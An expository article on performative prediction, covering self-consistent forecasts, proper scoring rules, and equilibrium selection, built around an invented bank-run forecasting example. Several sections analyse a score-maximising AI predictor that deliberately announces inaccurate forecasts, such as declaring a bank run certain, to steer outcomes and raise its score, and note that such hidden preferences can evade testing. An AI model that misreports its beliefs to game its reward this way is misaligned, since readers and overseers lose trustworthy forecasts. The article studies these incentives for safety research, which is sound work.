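# Equilibrium selection criteria and the self-consistent forecasts of a single predictor

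## What is a self-consistent forecast, and why can there be several?

A self-consistent forecast is a public forecast that is still accurate after people have heard it and reacted to it. The idea matters wherever a prediction can change the event it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that picks the fastest road home from a concert. So many drivers then take that road that it clogs and is no longer the fastest. Other forecasts make themselves more likely to come true. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds of forecast "performative".

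Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains his argument that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made the forecast wrong.

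### Why at least one exists

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked when a public prediction could come true despite its own effects. They distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps to herself and which therefore change nothing. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year, since voters may respond to a forecast by supporting the likely winner or the underdog.

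A forecaster announces a probability p that an event will happen, and f(p) is the event's true probability after the announcement. The function f is called the response map. A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, when f(p) = p.

At least one self-consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. Suppose we plot f in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. A continuous curve between these two points must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, f(p) = p. Equivalently, f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at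 most 0 at p = 1, so it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. When there are more than two outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

If the outcome does not depend continuously on the forecast, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published chance of a run is 0.5 or more, and a rescue cuts the true chance from 0.7 to 0.1. Then no forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to a true chance of 0.7 and any other forecast leads to 0.1. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster draw its number at random and requiring only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, up to a small error, across a chosen set of tests. Forecasters can always meet that weaker standard, and Perdomo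 gives an efficient way to do it, which the 1954 papers did not. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a fuller model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A correct forecast can also exist without anyone knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response map, including how far the public will believe her.

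The argument guarantees at least one fixed point but sets no upper limit, because the curve can cross the diagonal more than once. If the curve starts strictly above the diagonal, ends strictly below it and cuts cleanly through each time, the number of crossings is odd, so a curve with more than one has at least three. Multiple fixed points require people to react strongly to the forecast. If two self-consistent forecasts are 0.3 apart, the true probabilities they produce are also 0.3 apart, so the public's response changes the probability by as much as the forecast changed. If the response were always smaller than the change in the forecast by at least some fixed fraction, there would be only one fixed point.

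### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, offer a small example with three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when they decide whether to take their money out. The response map is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

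The formula is invented and does not describe an actual bank. Everything after the first p is the gap between the announced probability and the true one. This gap is zero only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any other announcement is wrong. If the newspaper announces that a run is impossible, the true probability is 0.081, and if it announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 0.946. An announcement of 0.5 produces a true probability of 0.476, and an announcement of 0.75 produces 0.772.

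Those small misses matter if the newspaper tries to correct them. Suppose it faces the same situation repeatedly, and each time announces the probability that its previous forecast produced.

| First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| 0.550 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.505 |
| 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.840 | 0.856 |

The forecasts that begin at 0.2 and 0.8 approach 0.1 and 0.9 in smaller and smaller steps, while the two that begin on either side of 0.6 move away from it in larger and larger steps. If the newspaper keeps going, the lower of these two ends up at 0.1 and the higher at 0.9, although they began only 0.1 apart. The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether the point attracts or repels nearby forecasts. This matters only when the newspaper forecasts repeatedly, and if it publishes exactly 0.6 once, that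 forecast is exactly right.

Oesterheld and colleagues mostly read f(p) as the predictor's own belief after it has announced p, which for a well-informed predictor equals the true probability. A fixed point is then an honest forecast. They adopt this as their standard of honesty because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from p if p and f(p) can lie far apart. The standard is fairly weak, though. Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts match the outcome probabilities perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 also meet the standard equally well, even though the bank will probably survive the week under one forecast and probably won't under the other.

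### Measuring accuracy

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. S(p, i) is the score of forecast p when outcome i occurs, and S(p, q) is the expected score of p when the true probabilities of the outcomes are q. Higher scores are better here, as in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that much of the newer work reverses the sign and treats the score as a loss.

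The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities: S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. An expert then maximizes her expected score only by reporting what she believes.

Two strictly proper rules come up often. One is the quadratic score, S(p, i) = 2p_i − Σ p_j², which is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. If a weather forecaster announces a 0.8 chance of rain, the squares add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so she scores 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if it rains and 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain really is 0.8, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.68. If she reported 0.7 or 0.9 instead, her expected score would be 0.66.

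The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −0.22 after rain and −1.61 after a dry day. Developers train large language models to predict text by minimising the negative of this score.

The inequality that defines propriety compares different forecasts p against the same probabilities q, so it assumes that the forecast doesn't affect q. This assumption holds for rain. In the bank example, q changes with p, so a strictly proper rule no longer guarantees that an accurate forecast gets the highest expected score.

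### Many equilibria, one player

Game theorists have long dealt with a similar multiplicity. Their basic concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Many games have more than one. For example, two depositors at a fragile bank both do best to leave their money in if each expects the other to do so, and both do best to withdraw if each expects the other to withdraw. Palacio-Vera calls people who act as they expect others to act "trackers". He treats bank runs as a typical case and compares trackers to the players of the Assurance Game, whose two-player version has the same two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect.

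Both outcomes satisfy the definition of equilibrium, so the definition doesn't determine which one the depositors will reach, or which one they should reach. This is called the selection problem. A selection criterion is a rule that picks one equilibrium when there are several. The two best-known criteria compare payoffs. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everybody, if one exists, and risk dominance is based on what each player would lose by deviating.

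A fixed point resembles an equilibrium in that, once the forecaster announces it and the world responds, the forecaster has no mistake to correct. But these selection rules compare payoffs, and most of the payoffs are missing from the newspaper's problem. Although the depositors' gains and losses shaped the response map, it gives only the probability of a run after each announcement, not how much anyone would mind one. That leaves a single predictor with an interest in being accurate, and the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all pass the simplest test of accuracy, which is whether f(p) equals p.

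### Two kinds of predictor

How complete that tie is depends on what the predictor does with its score, and the phrase "rewarded for accuracy" can describe two quite different predictors.

A score maximiser considers how each possible forecast would affect the outcome and picks the one with the highest expected score S(p, f(p)), a choice the literature calls performatively optimal. The three fixed points can have different expected scores, because under a strictly proper rule the expected score of an accurate forecast varies with p, as a convex function. The predictor may also choose a forecast that isn't a fixed point. Under the quadratic score, announcing 0.9 in the bank example earns 0.82 on average. Announcing that the run is certain earns 0.892, more than any other forecast, even though the true chance is then only 0.946. The overstatement makes the forecast less accurate, but it also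 makes the run more likely and so easier to predict. A commenter on the blog post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that a predictor gains points both by becoming more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

An accuracy-only predictor takes the outcome probabilities q as given and matches its forecast to them, as the weather forecaster does, without steering them. If the forecast then shifts the probabilities, the predictor takes the new ones as given and matches those. It can stop revising only at a forecast p* that is the best response to the probabilities p* brings about, meaning that S(p, f(p*)) is maximized at p = p*. The literature calls such a forecast performatively stable. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best response to any probabilities is to report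 them, so the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain how an AI system might come to be of this second kind. If it learns from historical records, which its forecasts cannot alter, then skill at influencing outcomes never improves its score during training, and it may never acquire that skill. It may still understand that a published forecast affects what depositors do. By contrast, a system trained by trying out forecasts and learning to repeat the ones that score highest will drift towards the performatively optimal forecast, because those scores already include the effect of each forecast on the world. So knowing that a developer used a strictly proper scoring rule isn't enough to know which kind of predictor the training produced.

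Treutlein and Hudson think the accuracy-only kind is the safer of the two, partly because it reports its real beliefs and partly because it does not choose among fixed points to pursue a goal. The second advantage also makes its behaviour hard to foresee, since such a predictor would have no reason to move from either 0.1 or 0.9.

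## Does a proper scoring rule score every accurate forecast equally?

A proper scoring rule does not score every accurate forecast equally. If the newspaper announces a 0.1 chance of a run and that is the true chance, its expected quadratic score is 0.82. If it announces 0.6 and is equally accurate, its expected score is only 0.52. So a predictor that maximizes its expected score has an incentive to choose some accurate forecasts over others. If it also takes its own influence into account, it usually has an incentive to announce an inaccurate forecast.

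### Where the difference comes from

If a run counts as outcome 1 and no run as outcome 0, and q is the true probability of a run, the expected score is

S(p,q) = q·S(p,1) + (1 − q)·S(p,0).

For any one announcement p, this is a straight line in q. Its slope is g(p) = S(p,1) − S(p,0), the extra score the forecaster gets if the run happens, which we can think of as her stake in a run. At q = p the forecast is accurate, and the height of the line there is the honest score G(p) = S(p,p). One point and a slope fix a line, so

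S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

An announcement of 0.6, for example, earns a quadratic score of 0.68 if the run happens and 0.28 if it doesn't. The stake is the difference, 0.4, and the expected score at q = 0.6 is 0.52. Whenever the forecast is accurate, q = p, so the last term is zero and the forecaster's expected score is G(p).

Suppose we draw these lines for every possible announcement on one graph. Propriety means that at each q the highest line is the one for the announcement p = q, and its height there is G(q). The honest score G is therefore the upper edge of a family of straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses this argument with the signs reversed, because it treats scores as losses.

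Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a short algebraic proof, also for losses. In terms of rewards it goes as follows. Take two different probabilities p and q, and let r = λp + (1 − λ)q be a mixture of them, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Then

G(r) = λS(r,p) + (1 − λ)S(r,q) < λG(p) + (1 − λ)G(q).

The equality holds because the expected score of announcing r is linear in the true probability. The inequality holds because r differs from both p and q, and under a strictly proper rule, announcing anything other than the true probability lowers the expected score. So G is strictly convex, meaning that between any two points, the curve lies below the straight line that joins them.

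Conversely, if we start from any strictly convex curve and use its tangents as the score lines, we get a strictly proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel trace this result for finitely many outcomes to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in general. Choosing a strictly proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a strictly convex curve, and the curve determines which accurate forecasts will score well.

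An accurate forecast of probability p has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)² under the quadratic rule and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) under the logarithmic rule. Both scores are lowest at p = 0.5.

| Accurate forecast | Quadratic honest score | Logarithmic honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.325 |

A perfectly accurate announcement of 0.6 scores worse than one of 0.1 or 0.9 because the event is harder to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show this in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* by decomposing the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second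 is the variance of the event, which is large when q is near 0.5. At a fixed point the error is zero, so the whole penalty is variance, which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. The quadratic score for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice this penalty, which gives the figures in the table.

The variance term is harmless as long as nobody involved can influence the event. McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes that nobody can, as Boeken and colleagues point out. The newspaper can influence the event, so it has a reason to reduce the variance term.

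### Why the three forecasts cannot all tie

Perhaps some other strictly proper rule would score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 equally. None does. The number 0.6 is a weighted average of the other two, 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9, so strict convexity requires

G(0.6) < 0.375·G(0.1) + 0.625·G(0.9).

If all three honest scores were equal, this inequality would make a number smaller than itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for any three different probabilities, since one always lies between the other two. So no strictly proper rule can give three different accurate forecasts of a yes-or-no event the same expected score.

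A rule that is proper but not strictly proper could score the three fixed points equally, but only by making the predictor indifferent to accuracy over most of the range. A convex curve can't take the same value at three points without being flat between them, so G would have to be flat from 0.1 to 0.9. Where G is flat, the forecaster's stake is zero, and every announcement strictly between 0.1 and 0.9 earns the same score whatever happens to the bank. She could announce 0.2 when the truth was 0.8 without lowering her score.

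Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result, their Proposition 4, which also covers events with more than two outcomes. Suppose a fixed point p is a weighted average of other fixed points p₁, …, pₖ, with positive weights c₁, …, cₖ that add up to 1. By strict convexity,

G(p) < c₁G(p₁) + … + cₖG(pₖ).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of the other fixed points has a higher honest score than p. This means a fixed point that lies between others never scores highest. With two outcomes, the highest-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest one. In the bank example, a predictor that compared only the accurate forecasts would not choose 0.6 under any strictly proper rule.

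When an event has more than two possible outcomes, three or more forecasts can tie, because they can be equally far from the centre without any of them lying between the others. Suppose the possible outcomes are a quiet week, a partial run and a collapse. Three forecasts that each give 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the other two all have an honest quadratic score of 0.66. If the forecast of one third for each outcome is also a fixed point, its honest score is only 0.33. It has to score lower because it is the average of the three. Three-way ties are therefore impossible only for yes-or-no events, but a forecast that lies between other fixed points is never chosen, however many outcomes there are.

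### A small bonus breaks the remaining tie

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 tie partly because of the numbers chosen for the example. The quadratic and logarithmic rules treat a run and the absence of a run the same way, so G(p) = G(1 − p), and the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 happen to sum to 1. If the upper fixed point were 0.8, its honest quadratic score would be 0.68, well below the 0.82 for 0.1.

The tie also depends on the rule being symmetric, which propriety doesn't require. Suppose the newspaper's owners give its AI the quadratic score plus 0.05 whenever a run happens, whatever the AI forecast. If the true probability is q, this outcome bonus adds 0.05q to the expected score of every announcement, so q is still the best announcement and the rule is still strictly proper. But the honest score is now G(p) + 0.05p, which is 0.825 at 0.1, 0.55 at 0.6 and 0.865 at 0.9. A predictor choosing among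 accurate forecasts would now pick the one that makes the run likely. If the owners deducted 0.05 for a run instead, 0.1 would score higher than 0.9 by the same margin.

With a bonus above 0.6, the middle forecast also ranks ahead of the 0.1 forecast, but it still can't rank ahead of the 0.9 forecast.

Statisticians have long known that payments that depend only on the outcome do not change the incentive for accuracy. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. According to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), rules that differ only by such an amount have the same divergence, which is the expected loss from announcing p when the truth is q. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, shows that the payment shifts the expected score of an honest forecast by the payment's expected value,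 and adds that for most purposes there is no need to distinguish between equivalent rules.

The two rules are equivalent for a weather forecaster, but in the bank example they give a score maximiser different incentives over what happens to the bank. An accuracy-only predictor takes q as given, so the bonus doesn't affect its forecast, just as it doesn't affect the weather forecaster's. The bonus is hard to detect by testing, because if testers ask only about events a predictor can't influence, a predictor with a hidden preference for runs, equivalent to a bonus of 0.05, will give exactly the same answers as one without.

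### When accurate forecasts do tie

The premise that accuracy cannot separate the self-consistent forecasts does hold in some cases, such as when the rule is symmetric and each self-consistent forecast makes its outcome certain. Suppose a critic is so influential that whichever of ten songs she calls certain to top the chart does top it. Each of those ten forecasts is accurate and has an honest score of 1 under the quadratic rule, or 0 under the logarithmic one. These are the highest scores the rules allow, so she has no reason to announce anything less than certainty. Her score also gives her no reason to choose one song over another, though a small bonus for naming one of them would.

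Accurate forecasts also tie if we measure distance from the truth instead of the raw score. The divergence is the honest score at the true probability minus what the forecaster actually expects:

D(p,q) = G(q) − S(p,q).

For the quadratic rule and a yes-or-no event, this is 2(p − q)². Setting q = f(p) gives the forecaster's regret at not having announced the probability that her forecast produced. This regret is zero at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and positive everywhere else, so minimising this kind of regret gives no basis for choosing between them.

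Boeken and colleagues propose paying forecasters on this basis. They prove that whenever an accurate forecast exists, the divergence of a strictly proper rule is smallest at accurate forecasts and nowhere else, even if the forecast affects the outcome. The practical difficulty is that whoever does the paying doesn't know f(p). (If she did, she wouldn't need a forecaster.) She can estimate the divergence if the same forecast produces several independent outcomes. Suppose n similar, unconnected banks receive the forecast p and a fraction h of them suffer a run. For the Brier score, the estimate is

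(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the squared gap that comes from luck. If the forecast is 0.1 and three banks out of twenty suffer a run, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0067 = −0.0042. An estimate of a squared distance can be negative and still be right on average, which is enough for the incentive to work. In principle, the estimate requires only two outcomes.

The method won't work for a single bank in a single week, because that provides only one outcome. Where it does work, the forecaster has no incentive to prefer predictable events, which leaves the choice among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 entirely undetermined.

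### Why a score maximiser leaves the fixed points

So far the comparison has covered only accurate forecasts, but nothing confines a score maximiser to those. It chooses p to maximise

S(p,f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

Oesterheld and colleagues differentiate this expression. When p changes slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

At a fixed point f(p) − p = 0, so only f′(p)g(p) is left, which is the influence of the announcement on the event multiplied by the forecaster's stake in the event. Unless one of these is zero, she can raise her expected score by moving slightly away from the accurate forecast. The score she loses through a small inaccuracy grows with the square of the inaccuracy, so for a small enough move the loss is less than the gain.

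In the bank example, at a forecast of 0.9, the influence is 0.64 and the quadratic stake is 1.6, so the expected score rises by about 0.01 for each percentage point the newspaper adds to its forecast. It keeps rising up to 100%, so announcing a certain run has a higher expected score than the honest forecast of 0.9.

The logarithmic rule allows only a milder overstatement, because a forecaster who announces certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity. The next table gives the best announcement at each end of the range.

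| Rule | Best announcement | True chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, low end | 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| Quadratic, high end | 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |
| Logarithmic, low end | 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| Logarithmic, high end | 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |

Under both rules 0.1 and 0.9 have the same honest score, yet a score maximiser would choose the high end both times and help bring about the run. This happens without any added bonus, because depositors react more strongly to changes in the forecast near 0.9, where the slope of the response map f is 0.64, than near 0.1, where it is 0.4. A forecaster therefore gains more predictability by exaggerating at the high end than at the low end. For this kind of predictor, it is not enough to compare the honest scores of the accurate forecasts.

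If the best announcement p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

The forecast's error increases with the announcement's influence and the forecaster's stake, and decreases with g′(p), the curvature of the honest score. The error is at most half the steepest slope of f for the quadratic rule, and at most about 0.22 times that slope for the logarithmic rule. Choosing a different rule can reduce the error further, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for more than two outcomes, no rule brings it arbitrarily close to zero for every response map of a given steepness.

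### How common are dishonest optimal forecasts?

The problem can arise even when there is only one fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues show in their Proposition 1. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast p* that gives every outcome a positive probability, they construct a response map whose only fixed point is p*. Under this map, a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true probability, yet p* is still not the best announcement.

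The example uses the map f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*, a mixture of the forecast p and a fixed forecast p*. When α is 0, every forecast is accurate, and some other forecast p′ has a higher honest score than p* because the honest score is convex. When α is slightly above 0, only p* is accurate, but the expected score of p′ has barely changed and is still higher than that of p*.

The weight α doesn't have to be tiny. With p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the map is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 0.8, so the forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but its expected score is 0.6, the highest available.

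Proposition 1 shows only that such maps exist, but Theorem 2 shows that they are typical. Suppose f is drawn at random from a distribution over smooth functions, spread out enough that no particular combination of value and slope has positive probability. If the rule is also smooth, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly inside the range is both accurate and optimal. As the derivative above suggests, such a forecast would require a fixed point to fall, by coincidence, exactly where the influence or the stake is zero.

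The theorem has two limits that matter in practice. It excludes forecasts of certainty, which can be accurate and optimal, as the example of the critic and her ten songs shows. It also assumes that response maps with flat stretches essentially never occur, yet depositors may well ignore the difference between 10% and 11%. If f is flat around a fixed point, small exaggerations only lower the forecaster's score, so she could gain only by exaggerating a lot.

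The highest-scoring forecast can also be nearly accurate yet very far from any fixed point. In the supplement to their paper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a response map whose only fixed point is 0.8. For forecasts below 0.8, the true probability is slightly higher than the forecast, with f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p. For forecasts above 0.8, it stays at 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.68. If the forecaster instead announces that the event is impossible, its true probability is 2.4% and her expected score is 0.952. A reader who checked her record would find her only slightly overconfident, even though the only fully accurate forecast was 80%.

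Boeken and colleagues give a related example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A client will take whichever of two actions a forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the client takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the better action and still reports the worse one accurately, the client takes the worse one, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The client never tries the better action, so nobody discovers that the 20% was false.

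### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large the errors might be. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line response maps with slopes from 0 to 1. The largest error at each slope reached their theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. It fell again for steeper maps, because almost every forecast becomes nearly accurate as the slope approaches 1.

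They then considered events with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they drew a random list of five probabilities for what would happen if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A forecast that spread its probability over several outcomes produced an average of those lists, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 such maps and searched each one for the forecast with the highest expected score. They dropped the 52 maps whose search had not finished after 120 seconds, which left 948.

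The mean inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about this size. Half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. The mean distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. The errors correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread (0.411) than with how strongly the forecast could influence the outcome (0.31).

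These figures are weak evidence about real forecasts. With the random lists, declaring one outcome certain instead of another can change all five probabilities completely, and few published forecasts have that much influence. The 52 abandoned maps may also have differed from the rest. More importantly for the choice among several accurate forecasts, maps of this kind have only one fixed point, apart from degenerate cases. The simulations therefore measure how far a score maximiser moves from the only accurate forecast. They don't show which accurate forecast it would end up near if there were three, as with the bank.

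## What do payoff dominance and risk dominance say when there is only one predictor?

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can rank a lone predictor's forecasts only after we decide whose payoffs to compare. We could use the payoffs of the people who hear the forecast, or those of an imaginary second player whom Oesterheld and colleagues add to turn the predictor's problem into a game.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which proposes a method for picking a single equilibrium in every game. The criteria are easiest to follow in a game with two players who have two choices each.

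### Two depositors

Suppose a bank has two depositors. Each can withdraw now and get 0.6, whatever the other does. A depositor who stays gets 1 if the other stays too, and nothing if the other withdraws.

| Her choice | Other stays | Other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both depositors staying is an equilibrium, and so is both withdrawing. Each earns 1 if both stay and 0.6 if both withdraw, so staying is payoff dominant.

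Risk dominance compares what each player would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. If both are staying, a depositor who withdraws loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both are withdrawing, a depositor who stays loses 0.6. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, which gives 0.16 for staying and 0.36 for withdrawing. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, which here is withdrawing.

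The reasoning behind the product is that players with a lot to lose by deviating will stick to an equilibrium even if they have some doubts about each other. A depositor should stay only if she thinks the other will stay with probability at least 0.6, but she can justify withdrawing if she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the other will withdraw. If she treated the other's choice as a coin toss, staying would earn her 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 she is sure to get by withdrawing.

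Van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) lists four conditions on risk dominance that together lead to the product formula. For any two equilibria, exactly one of these must hold: the first dominates, the second dominates, or neither does. If the game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria, neither dominates. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must never count against it. The last condition, best-reply invariance, is that if two games give every player the same best replies to the same beliefs about the others, the risk dominance relation must be the same in both.

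Payoff dominance violates best-reply invariance. Suppose the bank charges each depositor 0.6 whenever the other one stays. A depositor can't avoid the charge by changing her own choice, so her best replies are the same as before. But each depositor now earns only 0.4 when both stay and still earns 0.6 when both withdraw, so withdrawing is payoff dominant as well as risk dominant. Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, gives a similar example. One equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 5 and the other gives each player 2. After an adjustment that doesn't change any best replies, the first gives each player 1 and the second still gives 2.

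### Harsanyi's change of mind

When the criteria disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that Harsanyi and Selten thought risk matters only if players are uncertain what the others will do, and that if one equilibrium is best for everybody, it is obvious what they will do. Van Damme finds the arguments "not fully convincing". According to Gold and Colman, even Harsanyi and Selten regarded the payoff-dominance principle as a temporary workaround.

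The weakness is that the reasoning goes in a circle. A depositor has reason to stay only if she expects the other to stay, and the other is in exactly the same position. It might seem that they could simply agree to stay. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such an agreement may be worthless. Suppose that withdrawing pays 0.65 if the other depositor stays, perhaps because the queue is shorter. Then a depositor who plans to withdraw still wants the other to stay, so she would promise to stay whatever she intended, and her promise conveys nothing about her plans. (With the original payoffs she gets 0.6 either way, so she has no reason to mislead anyone, and Aumann's argument doesn't apply.)

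Gold and Colman report that Aumann persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle, which he did in 1995. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and he selects the most probable one. Lahiri describes the change as reversing the priorities of payoff dominance and risk dominance.

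Hans Carlsson and van Damme gave another argument for risk dominance in 1993. Suppose the safe payoff is some number x instead of 0.6, and each depositor observes x with a tiny error. If x is below 0, she should stay whatever the other does, and if it is above 1, she should withdraw. She switches from staying to withdrawing at a cutoff between 0 and 1. When her observation is exactly at the cutoff, the other's is equally likely to be above or below it, so she expects the other to stay with probability 0.5. Staying then earns 0.5 on average, so the cutoff must be at x = 0.5. Both depositors therefore withdraw when x is 0.6, even if they are nearly certain of x and know that they would both do better by staying.

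The coin-toss argument is weaker. Gold and Colman call this sort of reasoning fallacious because the other player does not choose by coin toss. If each depositor concludes from the coin-toss assumption that withdrawing is better, each can predict that the other will certainly withdraw, which contradicts the assumption.

### What the depositors' payoffs add to a forecast

Now suppose the newspaper publishes a probability p that this two-depositor bank will suffer a run, and each depositor takes p as the chance that the other will withdraw. Below 0.4 they both stay, and above 0.4 they both withdraw. The response map is therefore f(p) = 0 below the threshold and f(p) = 1 above it. (At exactly 0.4 the depositors are indifferent, so the result depends on how they break the tie.)

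The forecasts 0 and 1 are both self-consistent, and each makes its outcome certain. Both therefore earn the highest possible score, so even a score maximiser has no reason to prefer one to the other. The depositors have a reason to prefer 0, because each ends up with 1 after a forecast of 0 and with 0.6 after a forecast of 1.

But the predictor may not be able to work out that ranking, even if it knows the response map perfectly. When withdrawing pays x, the threshold is at 1 − x, and the run is risk dominant when x is above 0.5. The predictor can therefore tell from a threshold below 0.5 that the run is risk dominant, but not which outcome the depositors prefer. The bank's charge of 0.6, for example, left the threshold at 0.4 but made both depositors better off in a run. So in this game, the predictor can apply risk dominance, which favours the run, using only the response map, but it needs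 more information about the depositors to apply payoff dominance, which favours calm.

### A second player for the predictor

For the bank with fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, we have a response map but no depositor payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues show how we can still construct a game from the map. They call it the oracle game, after "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

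The first player chooses the public forecast p. The second chooses a probability q, which we can think of as the predictor's own model of what will happen once p is public. They choose simultaneously, and their payoffs come from the same strictly proper scoring rule:

- the first player earns S(p, q)
- the second player earns S(q, f(p))

The first player's score is calculated as if q were the true probability of a run, while the second player's uses the actual probability, f(p). Because the rule is strictly proper, the first player's only best reply to q is p = q, and the second player's only best reply to p is q = f(p). Both conditions hold at an equilibrium, so p = f(p). Conversely, if p is a fixed point and both players choose it, neither can gain by changing. The equilibria are therefore exactly the self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, there are three equilibria, with both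 players choosing 0.1, both choosing 0.6 or both choosing 0.9.

The order of moves matters, even when the payoffs are the same. If the first player commits to p before the second chooses, instead of both choosing simultaneously, the second will reply with f(p), so the first earns S(p, f(p)) and can take her influence into account. She is then a score maximiser and, under the quadratic rule, announces that a run is certain. Oesterheld and colleagues credit this sequential version to earlier work on performative prediction.

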